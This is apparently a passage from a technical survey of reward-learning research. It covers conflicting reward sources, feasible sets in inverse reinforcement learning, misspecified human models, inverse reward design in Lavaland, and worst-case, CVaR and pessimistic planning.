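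The results were weaker for 1,000 true rewards drawn at random. AUP did better on 78% of them in the crate world but only 49% in the other world, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why. They also tried a version that penalised gains in ability but rewarded losses, and it behaved exactly like AUP in both worlds. So these worlds show that AUP avoids some kinds of damage, but we cannot use them to test whether it discourages an agent from gathering power.

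### Two sources that disagree

In these models, the agent starts with a suitable distribution over goals. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask how to construct one when the evidence conflicts. For example, Alice might say she wants avocado toast but almost always eat cake. A system that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. At least one of these systems must have a wrong model of Alice. Multiplying the two likelihoods, the standard Bayesian method for independent evidence, gives a poor result because every candidate goal is very improbable according to one source or the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to fall back on a broader distribution instead.

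Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) builds on earlier work that treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one. MIRD simulates two agents, each pursuing one of the two given reward functions, and mixes their behaviour in a random proportion. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would produce the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a distribution over reward functions.

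Every reward function in that distribution leads to behaviour whose average feature values lie between those of the two sources. Since the true reward is linear in the features, an agent that follows any of these reward functions earns a weighted average of what the two sources would have earned, so it does at least as well as the worse source. This holds for a noisily rational agent with the same β as the model.

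A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for each source being right about some features and wrong about others, so it also simulates agents whose weights come partly from one source and partly from the other. If the sources' weights differ on k features, there are 2ᵏ such combinations.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared these and five simpler methods in a simulated kitchen. The robot can make flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. The robot plans with a modified form of AUP that penalises only losses of ability, and only at the action that would cause them, so it can start on an ambitious plan and pause before it closes off an option.

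In one test, the first source gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough and stopped, which kept both cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour untouched, which kept pasta possible too. Unlike MIRD, MIRD-IF includes the possibility that each source is wrong about its favourite, in which case cake and toast are worth nothing and the robot should make pasta. MIRD's behaviour suits someone who trusts that one source or the other is right about what to make, while MIRD-IF's suits someone who suspects that both are partly wrong.

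A distribution can also be too broad to be useful. In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. One of the simpler methods treated each source as the truth plus normally distributed noise, which gave cake an average weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. This implies a chance of about 22% that the owner dislikes cake. The robot refused to bake a cake with this method, but baked one with every other method.

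Adding combinations can also bias the agent toward one source's goal. Suppose one source gives toast a weight of 1 and the other gives cake a weight of 0.5, with zero for everything else. Of the four combinations, two favour toast, one favours cake, and one is indifferent. In tests of this kind, the agent using MIRD-IF was more likely than the one using MIRD to make toast instead of stopping at dough, though both were less likely to do so than agents using simpler methods. Both also sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step had inferred that dough was bad.

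These results come from one toy kitchen environment, with five random seeds for each test. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that if both sources favour the same harmful behaviour, the more the agent trusts them where they agree, the less able it is to recover from the mistake.

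## Inverse reinforcement learning over all rewards and all kinds of human

The robots in the toy kitchens chose among a handful of goals that someone had written down. A designer worried about leaving out the right goal can instead allow every reward function, which in a finite problem means any number for any action in any state. A designer who distrusts the standard models of human behaviour can also allow people to be irrational in any way. The resulting hypothesis space always contains the truth, but it also contains many other hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

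### The feasible set

Suppose Ada is either indoors or in her garden. Indoors, she can read and stay there, or go out to the garden. In the garden, she can sit or dig, but she can't go back indoors. We see her in both places, and she always reads indoors and sits in the garden. A reward function for this problem consists of four numbers, one for each activity.

The feasible set contains every reward function that explains the observed behaviour under a given model of the human. The simplest model is that Ada behaves optimally. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much, reading forever is worth 10 × read, and going out and then sitting forever is worth out + 9 × sit. Her behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when

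read ≥ 0.1 × out + 0.9 × sit, and sit ≥ dig

A reward function that gives all four activities the same reward, such as 5, meets both conditions, because someone who values everything equally can't make a mistake. We can also multiply a feasible reward function by any positive number, or add the same amount to all four rewards, and it stays feasible, so the feasible set is unbounded.

The set also contains some odder reward functions. One gives 1 for reading, 10 for going out, and nothing for sitting or digging. It fits Ada's behaviour because she can go out only once, so she loses nothing by staying in. This reward function does no harm in the original house, but if the door jams, so that trying to go out leaves her indoors, an agent that maximises it will try the door forever.

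Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use a general formula for the feasible set of an optimal demonstrator:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − c(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) can be any number for each state. c(s, a) is zero for actions the person takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The feasible reward functions are exactly those given by some such V and c. For the reward function that goes wrong when the door jams, V is 10 indoors and 0 in the garden, and c is zero everywhere.

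A noisily rational person's choices reveal more about their rewards, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how bad those mistakes are. If β is 1 and Ada reads 88% of the time, going out must be worth about 2 less to her than reading. Her choices then determine how much worse each action is than the best one, which rules out the constant reward functions. But they don't constrain V, so the feasible set is still unbounded.

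### Why the learner needs a bound

Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of acting on a feasible set into three groups. Methods in the first group pick any feasible reward function and use it as if it were the right one, which risks the jammed door. Those in the second choose the behaviour with the smallest loss under the least favourable feasible reward function, and those in the third minimise the average loss over the feasible reward functions. If rewards can be any size, neither the worst-case methods nor the averaging ones work.

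To see why the worst case fails, suppose the cup-carrying robot's owner always takes the low route, and then something blocks it. The straight route may have been worth as much to the owner as the low one, and k more than the middle route, or the straight and middle routes may be the other way round. Whichever route the robot takes, it may lose k, and tossing a coin loses k/2 on average in both cases. Since k can be as large as we like, every choice has an infinite worst-case loss, and the method cannot rank them. Lazzati and Metelli prove the same for an example with three actions. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, k is at most 2, and tossing the coin limits the expected loss to 1.

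The weights in an average must add up to one. A flat prior gives every real number the same weight, so its total is infinite, and statisticians call it improper. Observing Ada doesn't fix this, because the set of remaining reward functions is also unbounded.

A Gaussian prior avoids the problem by making large rewards improbable without ruling them out. Bajgar and colleagues use one in their method for keeping a full posterior. They infer the long-run value of each action, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward. The subtraction is a single step, whereas computing values from rewards requires solving a planning problem.

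### A cube is not neutral

The more common solution, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, is a uniform prior over a cube. Every reward lies between −1 and 1, and every combination gets the same weight. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior treats some behavior as more likely than other behavior, even though it seems neutral about what the person wants.

One of their examples, in which the person behaves optimally, has the same structure as Ada's house and garden. As the discount factor approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Going out happens only once, so its reward stops mattering, and the best behaviour depends only on how reading, sitting and digging compare. Ada's behaviour is optimal if reading is worth at least as much as sitting, and sitting at least as much as digging. This is one of six equally likely orders, and the whole cube has a volume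 of 16, so the rewards that make her behaviour optimal have a volume of 16/6, or 8/3. An equal share among the four possible behaviours would be 4. The same method gives the volumes for the other three behaviours.

| Indoors | In the garden | Optimal when | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Sit | Reading beats sitting, which beats digging | 1/6 |
| Read | Dig | Reading beats digging, which beats sitting | 1/6 |
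| Go out | Sit | Sitting is best | 1/3 |
| Go out | Dig | Digging is best | 1/3 |

Before seeing Ada do anything, the learner therefore expects her to go out with probability 2/3, because going out lets her choose the better of two garden activities, and staying in is better only if she values reading more than both. Turner's result that most reward functions favour keeping options open has a similar cause. The bias can be more extreme when rewards depend only on where a person is. Someone who keeps moving back and forth between two rooms is then behaving optimally only if both rooms are worth exactly the same, which has probability zero under the cube.

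It is debatable whether this is a fault. If reading, sitting and digging are equally likely to be Ada's favourite, 2/3 is the correct probability that she goes out. Lazzati and Metelli instead want all behaviours to be equally likely, and in Ada's house no prior can make both the favourites and the behaviours equally likely. They also prove that if the environment is drawn at random, the cube on average favours no deterministic behaviour of an optimal expert over another. Its bias towards going out comes from the layout of the house and garden.

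Lazzati and Metelli's replacement is uniform over a different set, which limits the values V and the costs c instead of the rewards. Each behaviour has its own region of permitted values and costs, and converting that region to rewards multiplies its volume by a factor that depends on the behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the factor is 0.01 if Ada reads and 0.1 if she goes out, so equal limits would make going out ten times as likely as reading. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the limit on V for each behaviour so that the resulting volumes are equal.

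This prior depends on the environment, which would be strange for a belief about what Ada wants, but Lazzati and Metelli use it only as a mathematical device for choosing what to do. They warn that it may be biased in a different environment. Its neutrality between behaviours stops mattering once the learner has seen everything Ada does, because the prior probability of her behaviour then cancels out. Only how the prior spreads its weight within the feasible set still matters.

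### Planning with the centre of the set

An agent that minimises its average loss acts as if the average reward were the true one, so it needs only the centre of the part of the feasible set that the prior allows. Lazzati and Metelli work out this centre exactly. For an optimal demonstrator, the centre assigns a reward of 1 to the action taken in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. For Ada, reading and sitting get 1, and going out and digging get 0. In a state the demonstrator never visited, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

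For a noisily rational person, an action's reward is the logarithm of how often they take it divided by how often they take their most common action. Suppose the cup-carrying robot's owner takes the low route 71% of the time, the middle one 26% and the straight one 3.5%. The rewards are about 0, −1 and −3, so the robot takes the middle route when something blocks the low one. A perfectly rational owner would always take the low route, which wouldn't reveal their second choice, and the centre would give both remaining routes a reward of 0.

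In their simulations, Lazzati and Metelli used a grid of 100 squares and then reversed the controls, so that pressing left moved the agent right. In one simulation, the demonstrator went right for a few steps and stopped. The agent that planned with the centre tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares the demonstrator had visited. It behaved much like a pure imitator, which matches how often the demonstrator took each action in each square. The main difference was that the imitator gave the most weight to the squares the demonstrator visited most, while the other agent weighted all visited squares equally.

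When a learner considers every reward function and has no further information, learning a goal therefore comes close to copying. Copying is a reasonable default, but people often want to learn a reward function so that an agent can do well where copying fails. The simulations don't test whether the agent can do this, because they compare it with an imitator and not with what the demonstrator would have wanted in the new grid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers considered a closely related reward, found that it could produce errors in new environments, and added assumptions to shrink the feasible set.

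### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Another way to shrink the set is to watch more people. This is difficult if none of them behaves optimally, because a learner that assumes they do will exclude the true reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a margin ε. A reward function is feasible for a demonstrator if their behaviour is within ε of optimal under it. The learner keeps only the reward functions that are feasible for every demonstrator. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to one, which fixes their scale.

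Suppose two cooks each make soup half the time and bread half the time. One makes good soup but burns the bread, and the other does the reverse. The true reward function gives 1/2 to good soup, 1/2 to good bread and nothing to burnt food. A perfect cook would earn 1/2 on average and each of these earns 1/4, so we set ε to 1/4 for both. If we know that burnt food is worthless, the first cook's margin means good soup is worth at least 1/2, and the second cook's means the same for good bread. Together, the two margins identify the reward exactly, even though each cook always burns one of the dishes.

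But the margins alone do not show that burnt food is worthless. A constant reward function fits just as well, and so does one that gives 1/2 to burnt soup and 1/2 to burnt bread, because each cook burns one of the two. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward function that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse. In this example, comparing the cooks with a novice who burns everything would be enough to select the reward function that makes burnt food worthless.

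They tested this on a grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. To score a learned reward function, they measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under it. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A standard maximum-entropy method, which looks for the reward function that makes the pooled demonstrations most probable, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

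They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require five software tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would get, because most of what it learned from was wrong.

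The method requires a margin, ε, for how bad each demonstrator is. If ε is too small, the learner permanently excludes the true reward function, and if it is too large, the set of possible reward functions stays broad. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous margins and tightening them while checking performance, but they have no principled way to set them.

### People who may be irrational in any way

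Kim and colleagues allow people to be worse than optimal by a known amount. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what a learner can infer if it knows nothing about how rational people are. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

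Many pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour. Three of them explain everything that Ada does:

| Planner | Reward function | Why Ada reads indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ada does, 0 for anything else | She likes reading |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ada does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes reading and always does what she likes least |
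| Fixed: reads indoors and sits outdoors, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and is acting out of habit |

The reward function in the first row is the one Lazzati and Metelli found at the centre of the feasible set. They use it as a sensible compromise for someone they assume to be rational. Mindermann and Armstrong consider it a degenerate answer because it treats everything a person does, including their mistakes, as exactly what they wanted.

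A fixed planner ignores the reward function, so it can be paired with any reward function and still explain the behaviour. The learner therefore cannot rule out any reward function R or its opposite, −R, which makes the possible loss very large. Suppose the cup-carrying robot doesn't know whether its owner likes or dislikes lowness. The straight, low and middle routes score 0, 3 and 2 for lowness. The middle route loses 1 if the owner likes lowness and 2 if the owner dislikes it. For every route, the two losses add up to 3, the gap between the best and worst scores. So whatever the robot does, even if it chooses at random, its expected loss is at least 1.5 under one of the two reward functions. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the general version for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. They showed that for any policy, the loss under some reward function is at least half the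 maximum possible.

Researchers have long known that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves their reward function ambiguous. Watching the person in many different environments can reduce that ambiguity, but it does not help when the planner is unknown, because the three planners can also account for behaviour in the new environments.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore give the learner a simplicity prior, under which a pair becomes half as likely for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. They argue in three steps that this prior favours the wrong pairs.

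Given a program for any pair that fits, a few more bits are enough to run the planner on the reward function and produce the person's behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few more bits also turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs, because each of them just refers to what the person does. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

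The last step is the claim that the pair we would endorse is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and in which situations. In one experiment, people were willing to pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, which can't be determined from the behaviour alone. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Mindermann and Armstrong present this step as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

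Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is a million bits long. If a degenerate pair takes 100 more bits and the reasonable pair takes 1,000 more, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pair by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1. The evidence can't change these odds because both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly. The Occam factor can't change them either, because it penalises a model for possibilities that the data have ruled out, and neither pair has any.

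The last step of this argument may be wrong, because a person's brain may really contain something like a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for their behaviour might then run one on the other, and the reasonable pair would need almost no extra bits. But the simplicity prior would still fail, because the degenerate pairs would be only a few bits longer. The same is true of the reasonable pair with both parts reversed, where the planner acts against its reward function and the reward function has the opposite sign. A planner that searches for the lowest reward can be written in as short a program as one that searches for the highest.

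The result also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the program for the reasonable pair is a single character, but its designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable.

### Assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational, which it cannot get from observing behaviour. A designer might assume, for example, that when people say they regret a choice, it was usually a mistake. Noisy rationality is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that, with a few weak assumptions, the learner can infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, and argue that this is possible only because people already share such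 assumptions.

The robot can't settle whether its owner likes lowness just by asking, because talking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want. The robot has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their preferences. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, and all inference needs some prior, so one could fairly say that the theorem rules out only a kind of learner that nobody would build. But this case is unusual. A wrong theory in physics eventually makes a bad prediction, whereas a mistake here would never come to light, because all three explanations of Ada's behaviour will always make the same predictions.

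Another suggestion relies on people having similar biases. If designers know the reward function in some tasks, they can learn from those tasks how people plan, then use the learned planner to infer reward functions elsewhere. This assumes that people plan the same way in tasks where the reward function is unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong describe, as a promising first try, an attempt to learn a flexible planner that starts as noisily rational and then adapts to someone who makes systematic errors. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rohin Shah and colleagues reported in 2019 on learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that the approach had significant practical problems.

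Designers can also write particular biases into the model by hand. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and overweighting immediate rewards. Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every night, but nine mornings out of ten turns it off and goes back to sleep. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that they prefer to sleep, and becomes more certain as the mornings accumulate. A learner whose model includes the bias toward immediate rewards can consider the possibility that they want to get up. But people have many biases, and any model will leave some out.

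### Which errors in the human model are harmless

If every model of people is wrong, it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for learners with unlimited data. They ask whether the learned reward function has the same best behaviour as the true one, and whether it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order.

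A learner that assumes noisy rationality correctly identifies the best behaviour as long as the person takes the best action most often in every state and takes every other action at least occasionally. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. However, the reward function the learner infers may be wrong about everything except the best option. Suppose an owner prefers lower routes, and takes the low route half the time, the straight one 30% of the time and the middle one 20%. The robot correctly infers that the low route is best, but wrongly infers that the straight route is second best. If something blocks the low route, the robot takes the straight one, although the owner would rather have the middle one.

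Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the noisily rational model can be wrong only about β if it is to learn the whole ranking. They prove a similar result for the maximum causal entropy model, in which people balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied. If the learner assumes that people are perfectly rational, no error is safe.

The person who turns off the alarm fails even the generous condition, because their most common action is not their best one. The short-sighted person in *Human irrationality* who heads for the nearby reward fails it for the same reason. Random mistakes are therefore much safer than systematic ones.

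All three models also fail if the learner is wrong about how the environment works or how heavily the person discounts the future, because the values V in the feasible set are free. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state, changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts. This doesn't affect the best behaviour, so the learner cannot detect it. But an agent with a different discount factor, γ′, gets an extra (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) at every step. If γ is 0.90, γ′ is 0.91 and the garden has a Φ of 1,000, each step that ends in the garden lowers the agent's reward by 10. Limiting rewards to a cube doesn't remove the problem, because what the person really cares about may be small compared with this extra term.

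Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite reward functions are 1 apart. They prove that if there is any error in the discount factor or the environment, however small, no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed on the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. They call a distance of 0.5 very large because two reward functions that far apart are nearly unrelated.

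A tiny change in the person's behaviour can lead to an even worse error. Suppose someone with a β of 1 chooses between two routes, and their reward is 0.001 for the first and zero for the second. They take the first route 50.025% of the time. If its reward is −0.001 instead, they take it 49.975% of the time. A learner that slightly misjudges these frequencies can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

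These theorems describe the worst case and do not show that small errors usually do great harm. The experiments in *Human irrationality* are more encouraging. Skalse and Abate note that they confirm a wrong human model can lead to large errors in the reward, but also show that these errors shrink as the model improves. And if someone is almost indifferent between two routes, the robot does little harm by picking the wrong one.

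### When it helps to allow fewer rewards

Considering fewer reward functions does not necessarily make a learner more tolerant of errors in its human model. Skalse and Abate find that their results hardly change if the reward must be linear in some features, or if it can depend only on the current state and action. Errors in the human model that were harmless remain so, and most restrictions do not make any other errors harmless.

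A restriction helps if it removes reward functions that the learner would otherwise confuse. In the example with two routes, the designer could exclude rewards close to zero, so that opposite preferences always lead to clearly different behaviour. If the designer instead knows that the person cares about only one event, such as the cup reaching the table, an error in the discount factor is harmless because the discount factor does not affect which behaviour is best.

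The restriction can help even if it is only probably correct. If there is a 95% chance that the true reward function is in some smaller set, and the learner picks a reward function from that set whenever one fits, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with a probability of at least 95%. Skalse and Abate suggest that this could apply to sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. Someone who only wants the cup delivered has a sparse reward, but the owner who wants it kept low along the whole route does not, so a learner that prefers sparse explanations may settle on the wrong reward for that owner.

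## Planning for the worst reward the evidence allows

A learner that cannot tell its remaining reward functions apart can average over them, which is the expected-reward rule, or follow the worst-case rule and choose the action whose lowest reward under any plausible candidate is highest. The worst-case rule can keep a robot away from dangers its designer never thought of. But a single very bad candidate can determine everything the robot does, so its behaviour depends heavily on which candidates count as plausible.

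### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects the terrain to be only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When Rob comes across lava, that reward function gives the robot no reason to go around it.

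Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that Rob should treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. She chose the reward function because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, and it may be a poor guide anywhere else. They model her as a noisily rational designer:

P(written reward | true weights θ) ∝ exp(β × θ·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals that Rob would collect in the training environment by following the written reward, so θ·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour to Alice. A higher β means the designer is better at writing rewards.

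Suppose Alice can write one of two reward functions. One makes Rob take 12 steps to the target, all on dirt, and the other makes it take 8 steps, 4 of them on grass. If she really loses 0.2 for each step and 1 for each patch of grass, the routes are worth −2.4 and −5.6 to her. With β at 1, she writes the reward function for the dirt route 96% of the time. Now suppose she would also lose 100 for each patch of lava. The training environment has no lava, so neither the routes' values nor the 96% probability changes. Her choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and Rob's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. A robot that takes the written reward literally acts as if that weight were certainly zero.

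To calculate the full posterior, Rob has to divide each likelihood by a total over every reward function Alice could have written, and each term in that total requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, Rob estimates the total from a sample of reward functions. In the other, he acts as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward function produces in training, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

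### Keeping Rob out of the lava

If Rob averaged over this posterior, it would act as if the average lava weight were the true one, and its uncertainty would make no difference. Instead, it draws a sample of weights from the posterior and takes the route whose total reward is highest under the worst weights in the sample:

best route = the route that maximises min θ·φ(route), with the minimum taken over the sampled θ

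A stricter version picks the worst weights separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unknown materials. One sampled candidate scores them at −10 and 10, and another scores them at 10 and −10. Both candidates give the whole route a total of 0, but taking the worst score at each step gives −20. The stricter version was substantially more reliable in preliminary tests, probably because it works even when a different sampled candidate penalises each dangerous material, whereas the whole-route version needs a single candidate that penalises all of them.

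The main tests used random grids called Lavaland. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simplest test, Rob had a feature for each kind of ground, including lava, and ended up on lava much less often with worst-case planning than when it followed the written reward literally.

In another test, Rob had two sensors that always agreed during training. After training, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward could head for the lava if Alice had happened to put the weight on the second sensor. Rob couldn't tell from the training environment which sensor she had meant to rely on, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

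In the harder tests, Rob had no lava feature and instead received 50 raw measurements of each square. The researchers fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar ground, with the target worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. This left the reward for lava arbitrary. Rob still avoided lava, because reward functions that happened to penalise lava's measurements fitted the training environment just as well. Both Rob and the literal robot did worse when the written reward used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, because it could label lava as the target.

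Worst-case planning doesn't help if none of the candidate reward functions penalises the danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each kind of ground only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no linear reward function of those three numbers would come close to what Alice wants, so a robot that planned for the worst such function would be cautious about the wrong things.

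### How a tail hypothesis takes over

Suppose Rob can reach the target by a dirt path worth 5 or a shortcut worth 8. We first add a candidate, with probability 1%, under which the shortcut crosses lava and is worth −100. We then add another, with probability 0.1%, under which the dirt path is worth −100 and the shortcut is worth 8. We subtract the probability of each new candidate from that of the original one.

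| Candidates | Dirt, average | Shortcut, average | Dirt, worst case | Shortcut, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| With the 1% candidate | 5 | 6.92 | 5 | −100 |
| With the 0.1% candidate too | 4.90 | 6.92 | −100 | −100 |

Once Rob considers the lava candidate, the two rules choose different routes. Rob takes the shortcut under the expected-reward rule, and would until the probability of lava reached about 2.8%. Under the worst-case rule, it takes the dirt path, even if that probability is one in a billion. Adding the 0.1% candidate then makes the worst case the same on both routes, so the worst-case rule no longer gives Rob a reason to prefer either, although the shortcut is ten times as likely to end in disaster.

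A cutoff restores the difference. If Rob ignores candidates with a probability below 0.5%, it takes the dirt path. If it ignores those below 2%, it also ignores the lava candidate and takes the shortcut. Rob's choice therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the worst-case calculation, and Alice's preferences don't determine what the cutoff should be. The cutoff's effect also depends on how finely the designer divides up the candidates. If the designer split the lava candidate into ten versions with slightly different penalties and a probability of 0.1% each, all ten would fall below a cutoff of 0.5%, even though their combined probability would still be 1%.

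In Lavaland, the sample size acts as a hidden probability cutoff. A candidate with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a 10% chance. With a sample of 1,000, Rob would almost certainly draw the 1% candidate and would have a 63% chance of drawing the 0.1% candidate. Larger samples usually make an estimate more accurate, but here they also make Rob more cautious.

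A designer can also limit the set without using probabilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an agent that plans for the worst true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the written reward. The designer has to choose r instead of a cutoff. One variant also requires the true reward to be linear in known features, which makes it easier to see which features the worst case depends on.

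### Worst compared with what

The worst case also depends on where the zero is set for each candidate. In the example with only the original and lava candidates, suppose we subtract the shortcut's reward from both routes under each candidate. This changes neither Alice's preferences nor the gap between the averages. But the shortcut is now worth 0 under both candidates, while the dirt path is worth −3 under one and 105 under the other. The dirt path's worst case is therefore lower than the shortcut's, so a cautious Rob takes the shortcut through the lava.

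Since the zero is usually arbitrary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix it by comparing every route with the same reference. If the reference is Rob's starting position, Rob tends to stay put when very unsure. If it is the average behaviour from training, Rob falls back on similar behaviour. They also tried subtracting a measure of how much reward each candidate makes available overall. Comparison with training behaviour worked best, and they attribute this to the similarity between the training and test grids.

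The choice of reference can matter more than the cutoff. With the dirt path as the reference, the dirt path is worth 0 under all three candidates and the shortcut's worst case is −105, so the 0.1% candidate no longer causes a tie. But Rob would stay on the dirt path even if that candidate had a probability of 50%. Rob would take the shortcut only if it were better under every candidate.

### Averaging over the worst part

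*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) proposes a compromise in which the robot averages over only the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5% of outcomes for each plan. This average is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). With all three candidates, the worst 5% for the shortcut is one percentage point at −100 and four at 8, for an average of −13.6. For the dirt path, it is 0.1 points at −100 and 4.9 at 5, for an average of 2.9. Rob takes the dirt path without needing a cutoff for individual candidates, and would do so with any share between 0.1% and about 32%.

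The full method blends this with the ordinary average:

score = λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × average over the worst part

With a share of 5%, Rob takes the shortcut only if λ is above 0.89. Brown and colleagues let the user choose λ because the right amount of caution depends on the job. A car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner can probably keep going when it comes across an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

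The researchers tested the method on a factory machine that wears out in four stages. At each stage, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average but has a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior and used the worst 1% of outcomes. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. With values in between, it gave up a little expected reward for a large improvement in the worst outcomes.

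The reference point also mattered in a second test, where someone demonstrated a route that crossed only white squares, leaving the penalty for red squares uncertain. An agent that maximised its reward in the worst 5% of cases cut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the way round crossed more of them. An agent that instead compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red squares completely.

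The worst-case rule ignores probability, whereas averaging over the worst 5% can multiply a candidate's influence by at most 20. This cap limits how much an unlikely candidate can distort the choice, but only if rewards are bounded too. If the 0.1% candidate scored the dirt path at −10,000, the path's worst 5% would average about −195, and Rob would take the shortcut.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to environments whose workings the agent doesn't know. Bajgar and colleagues also use their posterior to choose cautious behaviour. Their neural network learns how uncertain to be only from the situations in its training data, so they recommend adding situations that the demonstrator never visited, where a cautious agent most needs a good estimate of its uncertainty.

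### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

All these methods guard against errors about the reward, but not against errors about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses broader hypotheses: world-models that predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive, given everything that has happened so far. The agent is an idealisation, since computing its posterior is intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

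A single number sets how pessimistic the agent is. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and goes down the list until their total exceeds this pessimism level. It then plans for the worst model in that group. If the three candidates in Rob's example were world-models, an agent with a pessimism level of 95% would consider only the original and take the shortcut. At 99% it would include the lava and take the dirt path, and at 99.95% it would include all three and have no preference. (Cohen and Hutter call the number β, but it has nothing to do with how reliable a person is.)

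The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, and let the mentor choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible reward.

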